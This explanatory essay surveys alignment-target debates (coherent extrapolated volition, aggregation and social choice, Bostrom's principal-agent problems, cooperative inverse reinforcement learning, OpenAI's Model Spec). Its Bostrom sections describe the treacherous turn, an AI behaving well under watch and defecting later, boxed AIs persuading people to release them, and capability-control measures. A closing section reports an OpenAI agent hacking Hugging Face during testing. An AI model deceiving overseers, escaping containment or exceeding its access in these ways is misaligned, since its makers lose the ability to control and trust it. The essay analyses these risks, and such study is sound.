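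A cut-off date is simpler. The AI could count only people who were alive in 2000, before anyone could make uploads. This is probably the best of these repairs against fraud, because nobody can go back and add voters. But it leaves out everyone born after the cut-off, and it depends on a date that the builders can't fully justify. Some families and nations grew much faster than others between 1900 and 2000, so the builders would have to explain why 2000 is fairer than 1900.

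Dai suspected that the moral theory underlying CEV was seriously wrong, and he meant the story mainly as evidence against that theory, not as a request for a patch. He took the theory to be preference utilitarianism, which holds that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. One reader accepted the consequence and argued that if most conscious beings were copies of Dr. Evil, it would become important to give him what he wants. Few people will find this attractive, but anyone who rejects it needs some reason for counting minds other than that they have preferences.

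### Starting from the goals people already have

Dai's story leaves aside whether an AI should extrapolate people at all. In March 2010, Ben Goertzel, who had taken part in the arguments of 2003, had proposed that it should not. Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, started from what people want and believe now. He called a person's goals and beliefs together a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". He included beliefs because goals often make sense only in light of them. The AI would measure how far apart any two such sets are, then search for a new set that does as well as possible on four criteria:

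- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that it has a short description.
- It is close, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- There is good evidence for the beliefs in it.

Goertzel explained his unease about CEV by changing one of Yudkowsky's examples. In the original, the AI doesn't count Fred's wish to kill Steve as part of his volition because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that Fred thinks sex appeal is a bad reason to marry, that he hopes to outgrow lust, and that he is really drawn to Susie because she reminds him of his mother. A Fred without this attraction would be disgusted by the marriage, so by the same reasoning his volition is not to marry her. Many people would let an AI overrule Fred about the murder but not about the marriage,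 even though it extrapolates his volition the same way in both cases.

Goertzel used "volition" in the ordinary sense of what someone chooses, so in his example Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie, and both wishes go into the aggregate. In a LessWrong discussion titled *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, a critic objected that the aggregate therefore includes, unchanged, people's wishes to kill outsiders, and that Goertzel had raised the murder without addressing it.

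The criticism is partly fair. The AI would look for one set of goals close to everybody's, rather than carry out each person's goals separately. Steve and nearly everyone else want Steve to live, so Fred's wish would probably be excluded, while few people would object to his marriage. Here Goertzel's method gives the better answer both times. But if most people hated a small minority, that hatred could remain in the shared set, unless it depended on false beliefs that the evidence criterion removed. Goertzel considered counting only the goals people have in a reflective mood, which would exclude goals formed in a fit of rage but not those based on a calm, settled hatred.

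Goertzel's method also leaves many choices to whoever sets it up, including how to average. Suppose ten villagers share ten hectares of land. Nine want to farm all of it and one wants to leave all of it wild. For each possible result, the AI raises each villager's distance from it to some power *p* and adds these up, then picks the result with the smallest total. If *p* is 1, no land stays wild. If *p* is 2, one hectare does, and as *p* gets very large the answer approaches five. A larger *p* therefore favours the majority less and gives more protection to whoever is furthest from the result. Goertzel considered this freedom an advantage and expected people to argue about the settings. He suspected that a precise version of CEV would have similar settings, and that one of them might determine whether Fred counts as "really" wanting to marry Susie.

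Goertzel had some experimental evidence for preferring a direct search to extrapolation. When he had a reasoning program repair a set of inconsistent beliefs one at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original ones, although a consistent set existed close to them. He admitted that this was not the same as CEV, but it does show that many reasonable small corrections can add up to a large and unnecessary change. He also thought that growing out of one's illusions is part of being human, so if Fred is wrong about Susie, he should find out for himself.

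Goertzel changed the name to "coherent blended volition" in 2012, in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, because many readers took aggregation to mean plain averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he borrowed the idea of a "conceptual blend" from research on creativity. If one villager wants a meadow and another wants a playground, an average might give each of them half the land, while a blend might be a meadow with trees for children to climb. People would also guide this process themselves, whereas in CEV software does. Fred could then talk to Susie before anyone decided what he wanted. But such a process favours people who have time to take part and argue well, and it cannot include infants or animals.

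### A small group or everyone

In 2012 some readers of LessWrong argued that an AI didn't need to consult all of humanity. If CEV works, they reasoned, the extrapolated wishes of a few decent people will include concern for everyone else. A small group is also easier to extrapolate and more likely to agree.

They worried about how much agreement CEV should require. If it requires too much, a minority who believe death is good for people could stop the AI from helping anyone live longer. If it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun. The programmers cannot use CEV to set the threshold, because CEV needs a threshold before it can produce any result. Basing CEV on a small group of like-minded people would make both failures less likely, at least within that group.

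An opponent pointed out a contradiction in this reasoning. If the small group's volition would turn out much like everyone's, the small group is no safer. It could be safer only if everyone's volition would contain something the group's members dislike, and in that case the group's respect for other people's wishes would protect those people less than a vote would. He still preferred a small trusted team, because he feared what the majority would want.

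The case for a small group is strongest for its own members. An AI that follows one person's extrapolated volition takes other people into account exactly as much as that person would want, while an AI that follows a group's volition might not. So each person has a reason to prefer an AI that follows only them, and if everyone acts on this reason, they will fight over the AI. A related suggestion, to extrapolate the volition of only living winners of scientific Nobel Prizes, had the more practical flaw that such a small group might all come under the influence of one person or ideology.

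There was also a technical reason to doubt that programmers should pick a subset of humanity for convenience. If a few hundred people are a good enough sample, a competent AI that aims to find everyone's volition can discover this and use the sample. It can also notice when the sample stops being representative, whereas an AI told to follow only the sample has no reason to correct the error.

### Why Arbital counts everyone alive

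Yudkowsky's own answer was political. Arbital compares the choice with a dispute between two scientists. One believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other believes it is a million times smaller. Neither wants to program the other's number into an AI, and both would be unhappy with a number halfway between. But they can agree to give the AI good rules for weighing evidence and let it determine the mass.

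Moral opponents can likewise agree on a procedure before they know its result. Suppose Alice wants an AI to follow her volition, not Bob's. She needs the support of Carol and Dennis, who will give it only if they expect her volition to agree with theirs more than Bob's does. They would all find it easier to count everyone's volition. Arbital calls this a Schelling point, a solution people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. By this time Yudkowsky thought a project should make CEV the goal of its second AI, after a first one limited to particular tasks, so people could agree on CEV well before anyone had to build it.

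Arbital then considers whether to include other beings from the start. It gives three reasons against including all mammals:

1. It might be a mistake. If people would care about mammals after more thought, their extrapolated volitions can add them later, whereas a mistake built in at the start might be permanent.
2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to become gods who rule over other suffering animals.
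3. Not all people care about animals. Those who do can use their share of influence to protect them, and it isn't obvious that fairness entitles them to more.

The first two reasons also support counting only the builders, since the builders' volitions could add the rest of humanity later, and the rest of humanity might want terrible things too. Arbital recognises this and relies on the third reason. Other mammals do not pay for the project, decide whether to allow it, or get angry at people who try to take over the world, so nobody has to include them to keep the peace. The same is true of the dead. Arbital's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, whose volition would probably be less alien than an animal's, but who cannot object to being left out. If most living people would, after extrapolation, want to include him, they can.

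This reasoning would also exclude young children and uncontacted tribes, since they can't object to the project either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people is worse than ignoring the dead, these people will live in the future the AI creates, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. But animals and people not yet born will also live in that future. Simplicity is the best reason for stopping at living humans, and it gets weaker once people can make uploads and argue about whether those are alive.

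A comment on the page disputes that there is an obvious stopping point. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants to count every creature that an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. Each can defend their rule as fair, and several would gain from their own.

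The commenter added that equal weight is an odd way to avoid a conflict. If builders want everyone to cooperate, they should give each person enough influence that nobody gains by fighting, but equal weight would take nearly all influence from the researchers, investors and regulators who could stop the project. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's political argument, but it does not address the moral argument that powerful people have no right to a larger say.

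### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A common answer on Arbital is that anyone left out at first can be added later if people's extrapolated volitions favour it. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020; first published online in September 2017) that designers would still have to make choices. He treated CEV as a problem in social choice, the study of how groups make decisions from individual views. Before the process can begin, designers must decide who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to aggregate them.

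Standing is the right to have one's views counted. Women first got to vote in the United States and other countries when men voted to let them. This supports Arbital a little, since it shows that voters can choose to include more people. But future generations and farm animals, unlike women, cannot campaign or argue for standing, and Baum thought that an AI that left them out could do them enormous harm.

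Baum also considered whether AIs themselves should be counted. In Dai's story a villain copies himself, but an AI may deserve standing and have an ordinary reason to make copies. If each copy gets a vote, humans may soon have almost no say. He argued that humans who refuse AIs a vote only because there are too many AIs are behaving like the white minority in apartheid South Africa.

People's views are hard to measure because they do not form one consistent set. An environmentalist may drive fast but believe that people should drive slowly to save energy. A self-driving car will speed if it learns from her behaviour, but not if it asks her. Baum cited a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6% a year to infinity. A benefit fifty years away counts about 22 times as much as the same benefit today at −6%, and for nothing at an infinite rate. The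 rates differ partly because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributed much of the difference to the studies' methods.

Extrapolation might remove such inconsistencies, but Baum doubted that it always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully from the idea that bringing people into existence harms them, and concluded that humanity should die out. He probably did not think so before he took up philosophy. Baum did not claim that one philosopher is strong evidence of what most people would conclude. He argued that a designer who chooses idealised views over common sense has made a moral decision.

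The last choice, aggregation, would remain even if designers agreed on whom to count and could read everyone's mind. Baum used a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In this version of it, three neighbours must decide what to do with an empty plot:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Orchard | Playground | Car park |
| Ben | Playground | Car park | Orchard |
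| Cleo | Car park | Orchard | Playground |

Two of the three prefer the orchard to the playground, two prefer the playground to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the orchard. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have a different one.

An AI could break the circle by asking how strongly each person feels. Suppose it lets everyone score the options from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores:

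| | Orchard | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The playground wins. But if the AI decides that Ann feels everything twice as strongly as the others and doubles her scores, the totals become 25, 22 and 12, and the orchard wins. If it doubles only Cleo's scores, the totals become 20, 16 and 22, and the car park wins. In both cases, each person's preferences and the proportions between their scores stay the same.

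The AI could learn these proportions by studying how each neighbour chooses between gambles. It would find, for example, that Cleo prefers an orchard to a playground half as strongly as she prefers a car park to a playground. But it would not learn how a point for Cleo compares with a point for Ann. Giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 10 is less neutral than it sounds, because it treats a person who barely cares about the plot as if she cared as much as someone who cares intensely.

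People also have values that they refuse to trade off, which Baum called protected. One person may think that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If an AI treats both values as absolute, it must weigh two infinitely strong, conflicting wishes. If it limits their strength, it misrepresents both people.

A system can combine people's views by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. It effectively counted messages rather than people, so a small group gained extra weight by writing to it repeatedly, and taught it to be obscene.

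Baum concluded that designers who use social choice to avoid ethical decisions will fail. Designers have a better reason to use it if they think people should have a say in what affects them, but they can still only reduce how much they impose their own views. He thought that whether an AI counts future generations or copied AIs might matter more than whether it follows society's views or a fixed moral theory. That is plausible for such large groups, but the choice between society's views and a fixed theory still matters because people could not correct a fixed theory by changing their minds.

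Someone could also change the society that an AI will measure. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes this as a challenge that earlier work had overlooked. The most extreme methods include fertility policy and genocide, which change who exists to be counted. A government would find either easier than the brain uploading in Dai's story. A reader of that story pointed out in 2010 that Dr. Evil could skip the copying and kill everyone who disagreed with him.

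Aggregation is also a problem well beyond CEV. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik find that work on alignment tends to combine the views of many people, often without stating the method.

### Enough apples for two people

People need a rule for settling disagreements only when they can't all have what they want. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pointed out that whether they can depends on resources. Two people who each want at least one apple have nothing to settle if there are two apples, but they may fight if there is only one. Sarma argued that an AI can serve humanity without getting everyone to agree, as long as it finds an outcome that satisfies them all. No one can judge whether this is possible without knowing what resources the AI will have.

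A superintelligence might produce so much that most present conflicts over food, housing and medicine would disappear. In the neighbours' case, it could find two more plots. The exact weights in the arithmetic above would then matter less, because nobody would have to lose.

But as the comment on Arbital notes, abundance helps only with wishes that people can satisfy separately. With enough to go around, everyone who wants an ordinary happy life can have one, but people with conflicting wishes for the whole world cannot all get what they want. If one person wants every galaxy full of life and another wants them left untouched, a larger universe gives them more to disagree about. More food also won't satisfy somebody who wants his neighbour to go hungry.

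### Members who want to hurt the others

Thomas Cederborg examined what would happen if a few people had wishes of that last kind. His essay *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* is about the version in which delegates for all people must bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would settle the matter, although no vote is drawn. Yudkowsky later accepted that this lets 1% of people extract everything from the rest if they sincerely want a bad enough hell.

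The same calculation works for any number of fanatics. If they make up a share *s* of the population, and their hell is *k* times as bad as the best future is good, the others must bargain as if failed talks would leave them with an average of (1 − *s*) − *sk*. This is negative when *k* exceeds (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 99 if fanatics are 1% of the population and 999,999 if they are one person in a million. The rule therefore gives the most power to whoever most wants to hurt others, and it doesn't help much that fanatics are rare, as some of Cederborg's readers argued, unless there is a limit to how bad a superintelligence could make things.

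The fanatics sincerely think that heretics deserve to suffer, and would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a certain but milder one. Delegates for the heretics therefore vote for the milder punishment, which could still be worse than anything in history.

Dropping the assumption of a random draw would remove this threat, but Cederborg warned that any majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He traced both problems to the AI adopting other people's wishes about Steve, an ordinary person who has almost no influence over which wishes it adopts. His remedy, to ignore hostile wishes about Steve unless Steve approves of counting them, is hard to apply when a wish concerns Steve only indirectly. For example, a wish for a world without pork does not mention Steve, but fulfilling it would restrict what he can eat.

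Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, extended the argument to every AI that does what a group wants. He compared a group to a man, Gregg, who wants to upload his mind and have his body destroyed. An AI that does what Gregg wants will kill all his cells, and nobody would say it had malfunctioned. In the same way, Cederborg argued, an AI could do exactly what humanity wants and be terrible for the people in it. Replying that such an AI must have the wrong definition of what humanity wants assumes that a group's wishes are always good for its members.

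The comparison with cells is useful but incomplete, because cells have no wishes, while humanity's volition is made from the wishes of people like Steve, most of whom want to be safe. A group AI could protect the group's members very well if its rules gave enough weight to their wish for safety. But Cederborg is right that nothing in the idea of a group's will guarantees this protection.

A rule that allows only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, would give everyone a veto. Cederborg argued that this apparent safeguard would rule out every powerful AI. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave is a heretic who does not want an AI to punish him. Whatever the AI does, one of them is worse off than with no AI, and a population of billions would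 surely include at least one such pair.

A critic replied that the AI might win Bob's agreement by compensating him. If Bob values each slice of his own cake at 1 and loses 1 for each slice a heretic gets, the AI can give ten heretics one slice each and Bob eleven, and everyone gains. Cederborg answered that Bob cares about living in a world with an unethical AI, and that no amount of cake makes up for that. The critic still thought Bob might change his mind after extrapolation, or the delegates might find some clever way around the objection, and guessed that there was a 20% chance that no Pareto improvement exists. The disagreement depends on whether even one person in eight billion would keep such a view after unlimited reflection, which nobody can test now.

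*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, which is based on Cederborg's ideas, calls for more research on such goals before anyone can build an AI to pursue them. The history of the bargaining proposal supports this. Yudkowsky's page described the proposal in 2016, but he did not add the correction until 2023. He wrote there that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

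## Nick Bostrom's two principal-agent problems

Yudkowsky wrote for builders who had already decided to serve all of humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how a sponsor, meaning whoever commissions the AI, could ensure that a successful project would produce a superintelligence that carries out the sponsor's goals. He divided this question into two principal-agent problems, a type of problem economists had studied for decades.

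### Hiring someone to find a house

John Danaher, a philosopher who summarised Bostrom's book on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains the principal-agent problem in economics with the example of buying a house. You have no time to view houses or negotiate, so you hire somebody to do it for you. You are the principal and she is your agent.

Her interests differ from yours, because she wants her fee and will never live in the house. She also knows things you don't, such as how many houses she really looked at and whether the seller would have taken less. Her private knowledge would do you no harm if she wanted exactly what you want, and you could refuse to pay for poor work if you could watch everything she did. Because neither is true, she can do a bad job without your finding out.

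Large companies have the same problem, since shareholders put up the money and managers run the business. Shareholders often pay managers partly in shares, which brings their interests closer together, and hire auditors to find out what the managers know. Neither remedy fully solves the problem. For example, a manager who owns shares may push up their price just before selling them.

### Sponsor, developers and machine

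Bostrom's two problems have different principals and different agents:

| | First principal-agent problem | Second principal-agent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The sponsor | The project |
| Agent | The scientists and programmers | The superintelligence |
| When it mainly arises | During development | Once the AI is operating, or is on its way to superintelligence |
| Remedies | Ordinary management | New techniques |

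In the first problem, a sponsor worries that a programmer may sabotage the project or use it for her own ends. Bostrom's remedies are careful background checks on key staff, software that tracks changes to the code, and several independent monitors and auditors. These safeguards require more people, make hiring harder, and involve close supervision, which discourages creative and critical thinking. A project that is short of money or in a close race may therefore skimp on them, and Bostrom thought the result could be catastrophic even though the problem is ordinary.

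The second problem, which Bostrom also called the control problem, is harder because engineers' usual method of testing a machine on a small scale and releasing it gradually may not work. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well while its makers could still stop it and to change its behaviour later, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in testing would then prove very little, so the project would need a solution before the AI gained a decisive strategic advantage.

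Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do. The project might cut it off from the internet and surround it with metal mesh to block radio signals, run it on slow hardware, or install tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. A confined AI is still dangerous if it can talk, because it may persuade the person reading its answers to let it out. Motivation selection tries to shape what the AI wants.

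One of his proposals uses both. The project gives the AI the goal of receiving secret codes, hands them over one at a time, and destroys the rest if the AI tries to seize them. The first code is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes it has less than a 1% risk of losing the next code if it cooperates, and at least a 2% risk if it rebels. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. If losing the code means getting nothing, rebellion is worth at most 0.98, even if success would bring the AI every later code too. The margin is tiny, but an AI that maximises its expected satisfaction would cooperate.

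One of Bostrom's doubts about this scheme, in Danaher's summary, is that the AI may fear a "regime change" among the people who administer the codes. Such a change would also matter to everyone else, because an AI of this kind works for whoever holds the codes. A general who broke into the safe would become its new principal.

In the second problem, "project" means the sponsor and the developers together. If the sponsor has solved the first problem, he and the developers want the same thing. If he hasn't, solving the second may give disloyal developers an obedient superintelligence. The sponsor should therefore make sure the developers are loyal before they learn how to control it.

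Not all economists have accepted that an AI agent would be so much worse than a human one. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson responded to a later scenario of Christiano's in which AIs gradually gain influence at our expense. He pointed out that researchers who study agency have found many things that make an agent harder to control, such as hidden information and noisy results, but nothing to suggest that a failure could leave humanity apocalyptically worse off.

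This is a fair challenge to anyone who cites economics as evidence of catastrophe, but it is weaker as reassurance. Most of these models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that a court can enforce their contract, and very few include an agent who is cleverer than the principal. Bostrom feared an agent that would find a course of action nobody had thought of and that no court could punish. Models that exclude such an agent by assumption are not evidence that it would be harmless.

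### The missing relation between sponsor and public

In Bostrom's account, the sponsor can be anyone from a single individual to humanity as a whole. Both problems are about whether the sponsor gets what it wants, so a project could solve both and still ignore what everyone else wants.

Suppose a superintelligence can decide where rain falls on a continent but cannot increase the total rainfall. Its developers are loyal to their sponsor, and it does exactly what the sponsor intends.

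- A private owner with farmland in the west waters his own fields and sells the remaining rain to the highest bidder. The poor districts in the east dry out.
- A state that shares the continent with three others waters its own provinces first. Its citizens can vote the government out if they dislike this, but the neighbouring countries' citizens can't.
- An international body gives all four states a vote. Three of them agree to share the rain and leave the fourth with none.

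These cases differ in how many people the sponsor has to listen to. In all of them, the programmers have betrayed nobody and the machine has understood its orders. The international body is the best of the three by this measure, but it also adds agents, since its delegates act for governments and the governments act for citizens. A citizen may know as little about what her delegate agreed to as a house buyer knows about the negotiations. Even if humanity as a whole were the sponsor, somebody would have to tell the developers what humanity wanted, and that person would be an agent too.

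One could add a third problem to Bostrom's two, with the public as principal and the sponsor as agent, but the comparison with hiring is imperfect. The house buyer chose her agent and can dismiss that agent, whereas the people in the east never hired the owner of the rain machine and have no contract with him. They need laws that bind him whether he agrees or not. Hibbard wanted roughly this in 2003, when he argued that owners, not researchers, would choose an AI's values.

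Korinek and Balwit later called the missing relation social alignment. They describe the harm to outsiders as an externality, the economists' term for a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Getting an AI to do what its operator wants mostly requires better engineering. Social alignment usually fails because an individual's goals conflict with a group's, so they look to governance. They want governments to enforce existing norms on the people who develop and operate AIs, and to design new norms that apply to the AIs directly. In the rain example, a court might hold the owner to existing water law, while a new rule might forbid any such machine to leave a district without drinking water, whoever gave the order.

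The distinction is easy to overlook. Danaher first describes the control problem as getting an AI to pursue the goals of the engineers who create it. A few lines later, he describes motivation selection as getting it to pursue goals in "our (human) interest". These are the same only if the engineers, or the sponsor they work for, want what is good for humanity. Bostrom did not assume that they would, and addressed the matter separately through what he called the common good principle. Without that principle, his two agency problems give a theory of control that leaves out the public.

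How much this matters depends on what the AI can affect. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences, as long as it can significantly affect only that user. They think that a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on the whims of any one person. For AIs between these extremes, such as those that act for companies or democratic bodies, they suggest combining the preferences of certain stakeholders.

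This is sensible, but very few assistants affect only their users. One that negotiates a tenant's rent also affects the landlord and, if millions of tenants use it, the price of housing. Dale and Saad also doubt that human preferences are the right target, because some people are sadists and humanity has a poor moral record. They think even an international body that represented everyone perfectly might give a superintelligence terrible orders.

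### Developers who disobey

A disloyal developer endangers the sponsor, but whether she endangers anyone else depends on what the sponsor is planning. If the owner of the rain machine means to dry out the east, an engineer who refuses to help him or warns the newspapers is a bad agent, but she may save many people. The finished machine could replace his soldiers and officials, so she is also one of the last people whose cooperation he needs. Bostrom's remedies for the first problem make it less likely that anyone will resist the owner.

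An owner could greatly reduce the chance of exposure by screening his staff and limiting who knows about his plan. Suppose he employs 50 engineers, and each has an independent 10% chance of speaking out about a monstrous plan. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If he screens his staff until each has only a 1% chance of speaking out, and tells only five of them about the plan, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The engineers' decisions would not be independent, since they would encourage or discourage one another, but a small, carefully chosen team is clearly a weaker safeguard than a large, mixed one.

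It would still be a mistake to rely on disloyalty. An engineer who can secretly change the machine's goals to save the east can also change them to suit herself, and outsiders could not tell which she had done. She might be wrong about the owner's plans, or make a technical error that nobody catches because nobody knows about her change, and so cause the kind of accident the second problem is about. The owner also has no reason to fear a refusal once the AI can maintain and improve itself, because he can then let the engineers go.

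Open refusal avoids some of these dangers. An engineer who resigns or reports the plan to a regulator leaves the decision to other people, who can check whether she is right. Governments can encourage this by protecting such people from dismissal and lawsuits. But this protection helps most when the sponsor is a private owner. If the sponsor is the state, she has to report the plan to the same state that is sponsoring it, and if an international body has voted for the plan, there may be no higher authority to tell.

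### How technical work took up the second problem

Researchers who took a mathematical approach to these questions mostly worked on the second problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an early research programme by Soares and Fallenstein at Yudkowsky's institute, divides the work into three parts. The longest is about making an AI reliable at all. It covers how the AI should model a world that includes it, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and reason about successors more intelligent than itself. The other two parts are about building AIs that tolerate their makers' errors and giving an AI the right goals.

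None of Soares and Fallenstein's headings is about choosing among people. The matter comes up in a footnote, where they suggest that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests". They did not want to benefit humans at the expense of sentient animals, or of sentient machines if anyone builds them. This group is much wider than Arbital's, which starts with living humans only. But the footnote gives no method for weighing a human's interests against a pig's, or one human's against another's.

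A year or two later, another group turned the second problem into a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches somebody act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. In the ordinary version, the person simply goes about her business. In theirs, she knows that the machine is learning from her, and both of them want it to succeed. The game has two players, a "human or principal" H and a robot R, and these parts:

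- a set *S* of possible states of the world
- a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what H actually wants
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which turns a state, the two players' actions and θ into a number
- a prior probability for each starting state and each θ, which both players know
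- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human (H) observes θ. Both players receive the same reward at every step and try to maximize the discounted total. The robot therefore has reason to learn θ, and the human has reason to help it, although neither learning nor teaching is a separate goal.

In a small invented case, a farmer called Rosa plants one row of a field and a robot then plants 100 more. Rosa can plant wheat or beans or leave her row empty, which is worth nothing to her. The robot can also mix the two crops. It considers three kinds of farmer equally likely:

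| Value of one row | Wheat | Beans | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer who loves wheat | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Farmer who loves beans | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Farmer who likes variety | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Rosa likes variety. If she plants the best row she can, she chooses wheat, and the robot cannot tell her from a wheat lover. It estimates that a wheat row is worth 8 on average and a mixed row 6.5, so it plants wheat, and the total with no discounting is 6 + 600 = 606. If she leaves her row empty, she gives up 6, while either of the other farmers would give up 10. A robot that allows for odd choices therefore takes the empty row as a sign that she likes variety. It then plants mixed rows, and the total is 900.

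Later papers studied how well the players have to understand each other for this to work. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) used models from cognitive science to describe a human who acts informatively and a robot that expects her to. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) considered what happens if the robot is wrong about how the human is acting. A literal human does what is best at the moment, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic human acts to teach a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching.

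The 2019 paper proves that in any game with shared rewards, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. A pedagogic human picks whatever works best with a literal robot, so those two do at least as well as a literal human and a literal robot. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot, which interprets her actions as teaching, cannot help. A designer who doesn't know which kind of human the robot will meet therefore has a reason to build the literal one.

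All of this work takes H as given. Before the game can begin, somebody has to decide whose θ the robot should learn, and the mathematics is the same whoever it is. Suppose Rosa loves wheat, and the beekeeper next door loses 12 from the spray on each row of wheat but only 2 from the spray on each mixed row. A robot that plays perfectly plants 100 rows of wheat, which are worth 1,000 to Rosa, and the beekeeper loses 1,200. His bees affect what the robot plants only if Rosa cares about them enough for it to show in her θ.

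A designer could add the beekeeper's losses to the reward with some weight *w*. A wheat row would then be worth 10 − 12*w* and a mixed row 4 − 2*w*, so the robot would switch to mixed rows once *w* passed 0.6. But the game does not specify *w*. If the robot belongs to a seed company, H may be the company, and then Rosa needs a weight as well.

Neither programme became the standard way to build AI. In 2024, Yudkowsky's institute decided to prioritise public communication and policy over technical research. Developers of large language models adopted the idea of learning what people want, but did it by asking people to compare a model's answers and training the model to give the kind they preferred. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), approaches based on human preferences dominate the theory and practice of alignment, and still run into the problems of social choice. Christiano's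 2018 definition of intent alignment also has a single operator, H. In practice, several parties had replaced the single human in the game: the people who rate the answers, the company that tells them what to look for, the businesses that buy access to the model and the users who talk to it.

### How OpenAI ranks several principals

When these people want different things, a model needs to know whom to follow. OpenAI answers this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, of which faithfulness to human intent is the foundation.

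OpenAI ranks first. It writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers, OpenAI's term for businesses that build products on its models, come next and may direct their own applications within those boundaries. Users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. For example, a business with a cookery app can tell the model to discuss only food. A user of the app can then ask for vegan recipes but not for help with a tax return, and neither the business nor the user can get the model to break OpenAI's rules.

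This order predates the October update. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already separated "root-level" rules from defaults that businesses or users could override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions.

If two instructions come from the same level, the model follows the later one. Mowshowitz discusses a user who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model reminds him of what he said. If he asks for one "even though I told you not to", it orders the cake. Mowshowitz would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly.

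In Yudkowsky's terms, the model may inform Fred's decision but must not replace it with his volition. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model can mention that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about his eventual decision as a decision he has already made. Yudkowsky accepted this rule for human friends but not for a very powerful AI, and OpenAI is applying it to AIs it expects to become much more powerful.

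The ranking answers the second principal-agent problem only if models follow it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the update came after the company disclosed that one of its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during testing. The new version also requires models to support attempts to oversee, correct and shut them down, which is close to what Soares and Fallenstein meant by tolerating errors.

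Members of the public who are not using the model have no rank. The Spec protects them through rules about harm, private information and the law, which take priority over users' requests. But OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may not change much in practice while the stronger rules remain. If a user did override the principle, the protection of Rosa's beekeeper would depend on whether the damage to his bees counts as a harm or as a side effect.

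OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. There is good reason for this, since a model that acted on its own idea of humanity's good could overrule everyone. But it also means that the public has to rely on the company. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an article on the previous year's Spec, Mowshowitz had warned that whoever has top-level access could point the system at any objective.

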